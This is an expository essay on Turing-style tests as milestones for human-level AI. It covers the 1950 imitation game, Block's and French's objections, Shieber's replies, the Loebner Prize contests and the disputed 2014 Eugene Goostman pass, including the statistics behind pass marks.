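# Turing-style tests as milestones for human-level AI, and the distance from passing one to superhuman capability

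## Turing's imitation game and how it became a milestone

In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a human using text alone. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game". Many people have since treated a pass as a sign that human-level AI has arrived, and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the test as a test of human-level intelligence in machines. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have now passed short versions of it. How much these results show about their abilities depends on details that Turing left partly open and later testers filled in.

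Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, means AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks. Definitions differ on how broad the range must be and which people to compare the AI with. A system is superhuman at a task if it does that task better than the best human experts. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A machine can be superhuman at one task, as a pocket calculator is at long multiplication, without being human-level in general.

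### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but quickly replaced it with a parlour game. He argued that answering the question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. In the game, a man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is which. C asks questions, such as how long X's hair is, and gets typewritten answers so that the players can't be identified by voice. The man tries to make C choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help C. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, though the man can also claim to be the woman.

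Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. Researchers running later experiments call the interrogator the judge, the two hidden players witnesses, and the arrangement a three-party test.

A literal reading of the passage has the machine posing as a woman. Jack Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, thinks it unlikely that Turing meant this, because a man takes B's part later in the same paper, and Turing said in 1952 that the machine has to pretend to be a man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* agrees with Copeland but notes that some scholars dissent. On Copeland's reading, the man-woman game still sets the standard for scoring, because the machine does well if it fools judges at least as often as the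 man does. Proudfoot states the same condition in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*.

The machine does well if judges err at least as often in machine-human games as in man-woman games. The threshold therefore depends on how often men fool the judges. If judges err in 40% of the man-woman games, the machine has to fool them in at least 40% of its games, but if they err in only 15%, 15% is enough.

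Turing called the imitation game a criterion for thinking, though he said elsewhere that he did not want to define the word. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so different from what people do that it would lose the game, so losing proves little. Ned Block and other philosophers later debated the separate question of whether winning proves much.

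### How a forecast became a pass mark

Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. These computers would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes). He also thought that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

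A judge who guesses is right half the time, so a judge who is right 70% of the time can still tell the witnesses apart fairly well. Shieber (2014), in *No the Turing Test has not been passed*, concluded that Turing was forecasting success at something much simpler than the test itself. He added that one could argue ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, had already met the forecast about thirty-five years early. That seems generous, because ELIZA impressed people who were not trying to catch it out, whereas Turing's judge knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine.

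Turing was far more cautious about the full game. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", a phrase that came from the mathematician Max Newman. Proudfoot recounts the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Turing's estimate for the full game was therefore 2052 at the earliest, compared with about 2000 for the five-minute version. Unless he changed his mind in the two years between the predictions, the five-minute version was never his standard for passing.

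Turing gave numbers only in his forecast. His criterion for passing set no length for the game and no number of games, as Proudfoot points out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, so anyone running a contest has to choose them. The forecast had judges making the right identification no more than 70% of the time, and so "fool 30% of the judges in five minutes" became a pass mark. Its best-known use came in June 2014, when Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed after it fooled 33% of the judges in their competition. Copeland replied, in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, that they had confused a prediction about the year 2000 with a statement of what counts as passing. Hugh Loebner, who founded an annual Turing test contest, and the psychologist Robert Epstein made the same complaint about the five-minute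 limit, according to HuffPost's *Don't Believe The So-Called Turing Test Breakthrough*. Judges in Loebner's contest had 25 minutes.

The confusion persists in *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026), which gives a five-minute limit as an example of the game's rules while arguing that there is no single Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the time, the number of exchanges and the percentage as adjustable parameters, which Turing fixed only in his forecast. That gives contest organisers some grounds for choosing five minutes and 30%. But it is a mistake to present those figures as Turing's threshold and then give a weak result the significance he gave a strong one.

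It is less clear whether Turing wanted contests at all. In his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), Daniel Dennett called the game a "conversation-stopper" and said the contests put it to an unintended use. Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered the paper as propaganda meant to persuade philosophers and scientists to take computers seriously. But Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment.

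### Why conversation looked like a general test

Turing's first version of the idea, in a 1948 report, was about chess. A weak player faces either another weak player or a program whose moves a human operator works out on paper, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing said that he had tried something like it. The 1950 game is not restricted to chess, so a program that only plays chess is useless once the judge changes the subject. Much of the game's appeal as a milestone comes from this change.

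Turing wrote that the question-and-answer method suits "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample questions included a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, an addition and a chess problem. He also compared the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a witness why a line of a sonnet has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day" (it wouldn't scan), then why not "a winter's day" (nobody wants that comparison), and keeps pressing. A machine that relied on a list of stored answers would soon fail under such questioning. Turing deliberately restricted the game to text so that it would test intellectual ability and exclude looks, voice and physical strength.

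Turing's sample answers also show how much a witness can avoid revealing. Asked for a sonnet, the witness declines, saying, "I never could write poetry." A person could easily say the same, so the judge doesn't learn whether the witness can write poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he explained that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because accuracy would expose it. To win, a machine must therefore hide any ability that far exceeds a person's.

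The test is therefore only as general as the judges' questions. Judges may raise any subject, but they can cover very few in five minutes, and the witness can narrow the range further with a cover story. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old who spoke English as a second language. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, considered this a restriction on the test, since it excuses gaps that would expose a machine posing as an adult native speaker. Turing would probably have allowed the persona, since he said in 1952 that the machine could use all sorts of tricks to seem more like a man. A strict reader of Turing therefore has to accept it and rely on longer games or better judges instead.

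### The choices behind every version

Anyone who runs a Turing test has to settle at least the following.

| Choice | Turing's version | What depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two or three parties | 1950: the judge compares a machine with a human. 1952: a jury questions one hidden witness at a time | Whether a suspicious judge can answer "machine" every time |
| Length | Open; five minutes appears only in the forecast | How many subjects the judge can raise, and how far he or she can press |
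| Who judges | An "average" interrogator in the forecast; in 1952, jurors who are not experts on machines | Whether the judge knows where programs tend to break down |
| What the judges know | They know that a witness may be a machine | Whether they look for signs of one at all |
| Incentives | The machine tries to deceive; the human witness tries to help the judge | Whether bored or joking human witnesses give the machine easy wins |
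| Pass mark | As many errors as in the man-woman game | Whether the same result counts as a pass or a failure |
| Number of games | Open in 1950; in 1952 each jury judges "quite a number of times" | How far luck can explain the result |

The number of parties affects whether a judge's general suspicion can distort the result. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says "human" or "machine". Turing worried that judges, afraid of being embarrassed if they were fooled, would say "machine" every time without proper thought. The machine would then score zero, but so would every human witness, and a tester who did not record the humans' scores would misread the result. A three-party test removes this problem because the judge has to pick one of two witnesses as the human, so general suspicion cannot lower both scores. The usual measure in a three-party test is the win rate, the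 share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. A judge who cannot tell the witnesses apart produces a win rate of about 50%.

There are therefore three pass marks in use: 30%, from Turing's forecast; 50%, from guessing; and the rate at which men win the man-woman game. A machine that wins 35% of its games passes by the first and fails by the second. The third is Turing's own criterion, and applying it requires results from a set of man-woman games. Small samples add more uncertainty. If judges err in 9 of 30 independent games, the error rate is 30%, but the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 16 percentage points either way. With a thousand games, the margin falls below 3 points.

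Rapaport divides judges into credulous ones, ordinary people having a friendly chat, and incredulous ones, experts who probe for the features they think intelligence requires. He finds that language models have clearly won over the credulous public but have not won general acceptance among the incredulous. Turing's preference for non-expert jurors makes the test easier to pass, although jurors with no technical training can still ask hard questions if the rules allow enough time and give them a reason to try.

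### Three claims that a pass might support

When people hear that a machine has passed a Turing-style test, they may conclude that it seems human, that it can do what skilled humans do, and that it is close to surpassing them.

The game directly measures only whether a machine seems human to particular judges over a particular length of time. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls it a test of human gullibility, not intelligence. That fairly describes a short chat with an unsuspecting judge. It fits less well if the machine holds out over many long games against skilled questioners, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards as much stronger evidence of intelligence than one short success.

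The claim about skilled work holds only if the judge tested the skills in question. In an ordinary game the judge has little reason to. The human witness is not a surgeon or a structural engineer, so a machine that knows nothing about surgery or bridges can admit it without seeming less human. Turing also allowed witnesses to brag but did not let the judge demand practical demonstrations. Near the end of his paper he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but he offered this as an aim for research and did not say that winning the game would show it had been achieved.

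The game supplies no direct evidence that machines are about to exceed people, because a player gains nothing by being better than human and may lose by showing it. Arguments for that claim need other grounds. One is that if machines can think, then very likely some machines could think much better than we do. Another appeals to the singularity, a supposed point at which intelligent machines design ever more powerful successors. In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, Warwick and Shah (2015) discussed views of this kind, which they attributed to Kurzweil and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. They joked that if those views were right, the people who enter chatbots in Turing tests were about to finish off the human race. The chatbots of 2014 plainly could not design anything. Designing more powerful successors requires a machine that is good at AI research, a specialized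 skill that an average judge cannot test in five minutes.

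## Whether passing proves or requires intelligence: Block's machine and French's questions

The philosopher Ned Block argued that passing the imitation game doesn't prove intelligence, by describing a mindless machine that would win repeatedly against judges trying to catch it. The psychologist Robert French argued that an intelligent machine could still fail, because judges could ask questions that would reveal it was a machine.

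### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block set out to refute the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. On the view he opposed, a machine's inner workings don't matter as long as its replies are sensible, so he described a machine that replies sensibly with almost nothing going on inside.

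Block imagines a test that lasts one hour. A person can type only so many sentences in that time, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which everything one party says is sensible, and records the list on tape. To make the replies convincing, they imagine a specific person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a teletype to answer silly questions.

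The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds every recorded conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C. The machine now finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

Block's machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, but only by matching strings to replies that programmers thought of in advance. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits is the programmers'. He compared it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Block said a machine would have its own intelligence if its designers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, so his argument doesn't apply to every programmed machine.

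### The size of the table

To see how large the list has to be, take an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, which allows 27ⁿ strings of n characters. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ strings of ten characters, 4 × 10²⁸ of twenty, and 10¹⁴³ of a hundred.

Most of those strings are gibberish. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible English strings only doubles with each added character. A hundred characters then allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, plausible strings. Block quotes a similar estimate by the psychologist George Miller, that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words.

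Block assumed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of Miller's sentences make sense and that an hour's test uses 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He also described a smaller machine that stores a branching tree with one reply to each thing the judge might say. The total then depends only on the judge's 50 sentences and falls to 10⁷⁵⁰, which is still too many for anyone to build the machine.

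Block didn't think it mattered that his machine could not exist. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. But the machine's impossibility matters a great deal for interpreting an actual pass, because it means that such a machine could not have produced the transcript.

### Shieber's reply

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, conceded that passing a Turing test does not logically imply intelligence. He asked instead what passing makes overwhelmingly probable, given very weak assumptions about physics.

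One problem is that a machine might pass by luck, as a monkey at a typewriter might produce one good conversation. A judge therefore needs a way to generalize from the questions asked to all those that could have been asked. Shieber borrowed the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which a verifier repeatedly asks a prover unpredictable questions and the chance of passing by luck shrinks with every round. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to at most half of all possible lines of questioning. The probability that it does so in more than 75% of k randomly chosen tests is below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000, which is much stronger assurance than a single pass before a single judge provides.

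The other problem is memorisation. Shieber generously assumed that the universe could store one bit in every cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across, about the smallest scale physics allows. He rounded the resulting limit up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table that doubles in size with each character of questioning exceeds that limit after log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 664 characters, which he rounded to 670 characters, or 140 words. The same calculation works for a store of any size.

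| Store | Bits | Questioning that a full table could cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The computer in Turing's forecast | 10⁹ | 30 characters (6 words) |
| 125 billion one-terabyte drives | 10²⁴ | 80 characters (16 words) |
| The universe, on the lowest estimate that Shieber cites | 10⁹⁰ | 300 characters (60 words) |
| The universe, on Shieber's generous estimate | 10²⁰⁰ | 660 characters (about 130 words) |
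| A store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger still | 10¹²⁰⁰ | 4,000 characters (800 words) |

Shieber estimated that 140 words take less than a minute to say. A judge typing 40 words a minute would need three and a half minutes, plus the time spent waiting for replies, so a five-minute game might end before the questions become too long for a table the size of the universe to cover. This hardly matters, because any table people could build would run out of stored replies within the first question or two.

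A machine that passes must therefore use some compact method that generates far more replies than anyone has stored in it. Shieber noted that this defeats only Block's argument and does not prove that passing is sufficient for intelligence. It also does not show which method the machine uses or how much else that method can do.

Block himself suggested a compact machine that would still be mindless. It would combine a fairly small set of stored trees with the tricks of the chatbot ELIZA, which picked out keywords, turned "you" into "I", and went back to an earlier remark when it found nothing to work with. People in a long test misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only has to do as well as they do can make many mistakes and still pass. Block gave no design for this hybrid, and he admitted that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size. The hybrid might pass in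 a friendly chat, but it would probably fail a long, hostile interrogation.

The forum post *The flawed Turing test* gives another reason for caution, based on Goodhart's law, the principle that the more people rely on a measure, the more they distort it. Developers trying to pass the test have reason to build whatever passes with the least effort, and that may lack the intelligence the test was supposed to detect.

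Large language models are compact in Shieber's sense. Rapaport describes what they do, to a first approximation, as "super-autocomplete". Given some text, the model picks a suitable next token (a word or part of a word), and then another. Such a model runs on real computers, so it can't be Block's machine, even if it has memorised many passages. But we can't learn from Shieber's argument whether the method that produces good conversation would also produce a sound bridge design.

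His statistics also assume that the judge questions the machine freely. A judge who sticks to subjects the program handles well produces what Shieber calls a "cooked demo", a transcript that impresses outsiders but proves nothing. The tester also has to prevent outside help. Shieber wrote a six-line program that passes two tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other judge.

John Searle raised a different objection in 1980 with his Chinese room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that a computer which manipulates symbols by rules doesn't understand them either, however well it converses. Shieber thought the argument rested on an article of faith. Whether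 or not Searle was right, his objection concerns understanding, not capability. Correct medical advice from the room would be as useful to a patient as the same advice from someone who understood it, so the argument has no bearing on how close a machine is to doing skilled work.

### French's questions

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepted that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but objected that the test demands a specifically human kind of intelligence. He imagined a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on their radar screens. Their test correctly rules out bullets and soap bubbles, but it also wrongly rules out helicopters, jets and bats.

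French argued that, in the human case, questions can expose the machine by probing the network of unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. He called these questions "subcognitive". Some rely on reaction times, since people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". Others ask for ratings from 0 to 10, such as how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, how plausible "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear, or how good dry leaves are as hiding places. French expected people to find the cereal name awful and the bear's name rather cute, because they would half-notice echoes of words such as "blob" and "cuddly". Neither name is in a dictionary, so the machine can't look up the answer.

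Before the test, the judge asks a sample of people 50 to 100 such questions and averages their ratings. During the test, both witnesses answer the same questions, and the judge picks as human the one whose ratings are closer to the average.

French believed that a machine would have to experience the world as people do in order to pass. He also thought it impossible to ban subcognitive questions, since ordinary questions depend on the same associations. Even physical differences would show, because a being with eyes on its knees would have different associations with bicycles, crawling and long trousers, though nobody thinks eye position has anything to do with intelligence. French repeated the claim in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) for any "rigorously administered" test.

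French seems clearly right that an intelligent machine could fail. It is much less certain that only a human life can supply the right associations, because people write a great deal about leaves, teddy bears and breakfast. In 2001 Peter Turney claimed that a simple program, PMI-IR, could find human-like answers to subcognitive questions by searching 350 million web pages for words that occur together. A reply, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, showed that the program failed on even simple examples and attributed this to its inability to take account of context and the relations between words. That was a good objection to PMI-IR, but it has much less force against large language models, which use context.

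French's scoring rule also has a weakness. It rewards closeness to the average, but individual people's answers differ from the average. If a typical person's ratings are off by two points and a machine's by only one, the judge will usually pick the machine as the human. To win, the machine needs to predict how people answer on average, which may be much easier than acquiring one person's associations by living that person's life. The judge also can't apply the rule without polling people beforehand.

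### The penalty for superhuman ability

A jet fails the seagull test partly because it flies too fast. Turing's addition example shows the same penalty in arithmetic. The witness's slow answer, 105,621, is 100 too low, which is what a person gets by forgetting to carry a one into the hundreds column. An instant, correct answer would have given the judge good reason to suspect a machine.

Turing noticed that the reverse game would be just as unfair, because slow, inaccurate arithmetic would immediately expose a man pretending to be a machine. He called the objection that a thinking machine might lose "a very strong one", but answered that we needn't worry about it if some machine plays well anyway.

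That is a reasonable answer to whether machines can think, but it doesn't help us judge how capable they are. Suppose one machine adds about as well as an office clerk, another never makes a mistake, and a third can also prove new theorems. If all three play the game well, they will all hesitate and make arithmetic mistakes, and the judge won't be able to tell them apart. Once a machine adds as well as the human witness, better arithmetic can't improve its win rate, and will probably lower it if the judge notices. The machine must be able to predict which mistakes people make and how long they take, but the judge still learns nothing about how much ability it is hiding.

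### What length and questioning can establish

A longer test rules out more memorisation, but length alone does not make a test general. A machine needs only a method for making small talk to get through two hours of it. To test for generality, the judge has to change the subject, follow up on answers and ask things the machine's developers could not have anticipated. There is also a limit to how long a test can usefully be, since, as Block pointed out, few people could pass a ninety-year test and nobody could pass a five-hundred-year one.

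An expert's questions can in principle show that a machine has expert ability, but only if the human witness is an expert too. Otherwise the machine can say it doesn't know, and a competent answer may even reveal that it is the machine. If a structural engineer asks about bridges and the human witness is another engineer, the machine has to match an engineer's answers, so repeated success would be good evidence that it can answer engineering questions at a professional level. To find out whether it is better than the engineers, the tester has to judge answers by whether they are correct rather than whether they seem human, and by that standard the sum 105,621 in Turing's sample dialogue is wrong.

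## The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

In 1990 Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, launched an annual contest to put Turing's game into practice. The most human-like program each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, even if it fooled nobody. Loebner also offered two larger, one-time prizes. The silver prize of $25,000 was for a program that judges could not tell from a human in text, a standard that the forecasting site Metaculus later made one of its criteria for "weakly general AI". The gold prize of $100,000 came to require pictures and sound as well. Nobody had won either prize when the contest lapsed around 2020.

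### The first contest

Epstein organised the first contest at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, and Dennett chaired the committee that wrote the rules. Shieber (1994), who served as a referee, described the day in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The committee knew that no program of the time stood any chance in Turing's game, so it made the game easier. Each witness, human or machine, discussed a single topic announced beforehand. Judges had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee found the judges through a newspaper job advertisement and picked people with no special expertise in computer science.

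Ten judges conversed with six programs and two humans. The committee had planned for four humans and about fifteen minutes per conversation, but rented equipment failed, and the judges had only about seven. Each judge ranked the eight participants from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were human.

Joseph Weintraub's program won, with "whimsical conversation" as its topic, and five of the ten judges took it for a human. A program that discussed relationship problems fooled two judges, and one that posed as a seven-year-old fooled one. In total, judges mistook a program for a human in 8 of 60 verdicts, or 13%. Both humans had better average ranks than any program, but three judges took Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a machine. At least one of them thought no human could know that much about him, so her expertise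 counted against her, as fast arithmetic would against a machine.

If fooling 30% of judges is enough, Weintraub's program passed more than twenty years before Goostman. Weintraub advertised it as the "first to pass the Turing Test", but stopped after Dennett threatened to sue.

### ELIZA's tricks

The programs were poor, and Shieber found them full of the keyword and pronoun tricks that ELIZA had used in 1965. For example, when one judge complained that Weintraub's program was making things difficult and added "aren't you?", the program asked why the judge thought it was making things difficult "for you aren't i?"

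Researchers call the tendency to read understanding into such replies the ELIZA effect. Shieber compared it to seeing ships in clouds. He thought people need this sensitivity to faint patterns to learn and communicate, so he didn't consider it a defect, but it makes a test based on fooling people very easy to pass. The effect persisted in a recent trial, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in which judges took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time, sometimes because it seemed too rude to be an AI.

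The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who entered the relationship program in 1991, had benefited from the effect before. In 1972 he and his colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with paranoid patients and with PARRY, his program that imitated one. The psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling which was which. Paranoid patients often ignore a question or change the subject, so PARRY's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by announcing a model of an autistic patient that never responded, so it ran on a typewriter with no computer attached.

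Goncalves (2025) argues that critics are unfair to hold the ELIZA effect against Turing, and that Weizenbaum co-opted Turing's test. This is a fairly convincing defence of Turing, because his test lets the judge ask questions, including trick questions. Colby's psychiatrists read transcripts and could not question PARRY, and the judges in the 1991 Loebner contest could not ask trick questions.

### Shieber's springs and Loebner's reply

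After the 1991 contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. When Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this, Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also forbade. The topic also protected the program, because a nonsensical reply counted as whimsy. Shieber called this strategy "PARRY's finesse" and thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole.

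He blamed the rules. He argued that restricting the topic does little to simplify conversation, just as Charles Babbage's calculating machine would have been no easier to build if it had only needed to multiply even numbers. It is also hard to say where a topic ends. The referees had debated whether a judge assigned to Washington, DC could ask about the marmosets in its zoo.

Shieber also objected to the prize itself. He thought a technology prize works when it has a clear purpose and sets a task just beyond what people can already do. His example was the Kremer prize of 1959, which offered £5,000 for flying a half-mile figure-of-eight under human power. Engineers already understood the necessary science, and a team won in 1977. He then imagined the same prize in 1492, awarded every year for the highest flight. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the aerofoil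 in twelve months, so everyone else builds bigger springs, and after twenty-five years the head of the committee announces that human flight has made little progress. Epstein had similarly concluded after the 1991 contest that AI had made little progress in the twenty-five years since ELIZA.

Shieber doubted that better rules would help. Entrants in the annual tests of language-processing programs run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, were drifting towards keyword-spotting and similar shortcuts. Those tests set much narrower tasks. He concluded that any test easy enough for the programs of the day would reward tricks. He proposed instead an occasional prize for important discoveries, with a committee choosing the winners.

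Loebner answered in *Why a Loebner Prize*. He wrote that people had discussed the Turing test for decades without running one, and that he wanted to develop the test itself. He also expected the contest to advance AI and measure the state of the art. He argued that a guaranteed annual prize would give entrants time for long-term work, and that weak early winners would encourage others to compete. He added that research on the springs might have had unexpected uses. For example, better springs would have spared Mozart the sore backside he complained of getting from the mail coach to Vienna in 1781.

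Loebner was right that somebody had to run the test to find out what goes wrong with it, and the first contest exposed many problems. But the record does not support his hopes for long-term work. In 1992 the number of programs fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again with the same strategy, under the topic "men vs. women". He won four of the first five contests.

### Later contests

The organisers repeatedly changed the rules.

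| Contest | Topic | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | One per witness | About 7 minutes per witness |
| 1995 onwards | Unrestricted | Varied, as below |
| 2003 | Unrestricted | 5 minutes per witness |
| 2004–2007 | Unrestricted | 20 minutes or more per human-machine pair |
| 2008–2009 | Unrestricted | 5 minutes per pair |
| 2010–2018 | Unrestricted | 25 minutes per pair |

Weintraub won again in 1995 despite the open topic, and entrants still hid their programs behind characters. CONVERSE won in 1997, expressing strong opinions about Bill Clinton and the previous night's news from the White House. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, it narrowly beat an Australian entry posing as a 14-year-old castaway asking for help online. A.L.I.C.E., which won three times between 2000 and 2004, matched the judge's words against a large set of patterns, as ELIZA had done on a smaller scale. The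 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that entrants had come nowhere near Turing's forecast by the end of the century.

Loebner had bad relations with AI researchers. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, called the contest a publicity stunt and offered a prize to anyone who could stop it. Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. Loebner (2001) told the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in an email that the original prize committee had resigned en masse. He added sound and pictures to the requirements for the top prize only after that. In a letter to Salon (2003), he defended the test modestly, calling it "one measure of intelligence". The last contest, in 2019, had no human witnesses, and members of the public chatted with programs they already knew to be programs.

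### A boy from Odesa

The best-known claim of a pass came from a separate event, which Warwick and Shah held at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), 30 judges each had five sessions of five minutes. In each session, the judge typed to a human and a program at the same time on a split screen. Each of the five programs faced all 30 judges, and Goostman fooled ten of them.

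Vladimir Veselov and his colleagues began work on Goostman in 2001. They gave it the character of a 13-year-old from Odesa, in Ukraine, with a pet guinea pig and a gynaecologist for a father. Veselov explained that Eugene could claim to know anything, but that his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". Since English was supposedly Eugene's second language, judges also had a reason to forgive odd grammar. PARRY's character, a paranoid patient, had similarly given judges a reason to excuse its strange answers.

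The persona also made evasion look natural. In one transcript that Warwick and Shah published, a judge asked how heavy Goostman was. It replied that its grandfather had taught it not to give away information about itself, and asked where the judge was from. Later it refused to discuss its qualifications. A cheeky boy might well behave like this, and each evasion used up some of the five minutes. The judge, an expert on robotics, decided Goostman was human.

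Some human witnesses made things easier for the programs. One judge asked about the imitation game and got the reply "I don't know. That was a long time ago." The judge was sure that this witness was a machine and that Goostman, on the other half of the screen, was a teenage boy. Another human witness, paired with a different program, twice claimed not to know their own name.

Simple questions could expose Goostman. Soon after the event, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, and it guessed three. Warwick and Shah complain that people who try a chatbot online already know what they are talking to, and such people will indeed be more suspicious. But a 13-year-old knows how many legs a camel has, so the same answer would also have given a judge at the Royal Society good evidence that Goostman was a machine.

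### Ten judges out of thirty

Ten out of 30 is 33%, but with so few judges the true rate is very uncertain. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 51%. A program that fools 30% of judges in the long run would fool ten or more out of 30 about 41% of the time. Even one with a long-run rate of 20% would do so about 6% of the time.

The organisers also tested five programs and announced the best result. If all five had a long-run rate of 20% and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would fool ten judges is 1 − 0.939⁵, or about 27%. The University of Reading's pass mark was "more than 30%", so Goostman would have failed if one of the ten judges it fooled had decided differently. A tester needs about 770 games to establish that a program which fools a third of its judges has a long-run rate above 30%. At that number, the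 margin of error, 1.96 × √(⅓ × ⅔ / 770), falls to 3.3 percentage points, which is the difference between a third and 30%.

The scoring was also generous. Judges could mark each witness as human, machine or "unsure", and Warwick and Shah counted "unsure" as a point for the machine. The university announced that Goostman had convinced ten judges that it was human, but *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah's paper on the transcripts, describes judges as fooled if they "could not say for certain" which witness was which. Judges could also call both witnesses human, as the robotics expert did. The 33% is therefore not a win rate in the usual sense, and guessing would not produce a score of 50%.

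Warwick and Shah concluded that a machine could pass under this scoring by saying nothing, and they accept that a machine that is switched off could pass in the same way. At the same event, a technical fault silenced the chatbot Cleverbot for an entire session, and the judge marked it "unsure".

### The dispute over the pass

Warwick and Shah defended the result by arguing that Turing gave figures for the game only in his forecast. Because he also mentioned a jury, they considered 12 judges enough. They had let judges talk about anything, unlike the organisers of the 1991 contest, and an independent adjudicator had checked the results. They also questioned their critics' ability to spot machines. An Oxford philosophy professor and his students had written in a paper that they easily told humans from machines in nine tests at the 2008 Loebner contest. According to Warwick and Shah, the group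 had identified the witnesses correctly in only five of them.

The independent checking and the free choice of topic were improvements on 1991, but the defence of the time limit is much weaker. Warwick and Shah wrote that five minutes suited the technology of the day, because it would be extremely difficult for a program to last twenty. The 1991 committee had restricted the topic for the same reason, to give the programs a chance.

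In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, Murray Shanahan disputed the claim that the program had passed. He thought human-level AI was still very far off and that Turing would have required much longer conversations to show it. The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight* compared the 30% threshold with Turing's original criterion. Nobody could apply that criterion to the Royal Society event because no session had two human witnesses.

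This disagreement is partly about what a pass means. Warwick had told the press that the milestone would "go down in history as one of the most exciting". A year later he and Shah wrote that the Turing test "is not, never was and never will be" a test of human-level intelligence, and that Goostman had shown only an ability to communicate. Most of their critics agreed with them on that point. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later told Communications of the ACM that people had taken the idea of the test "too literally".

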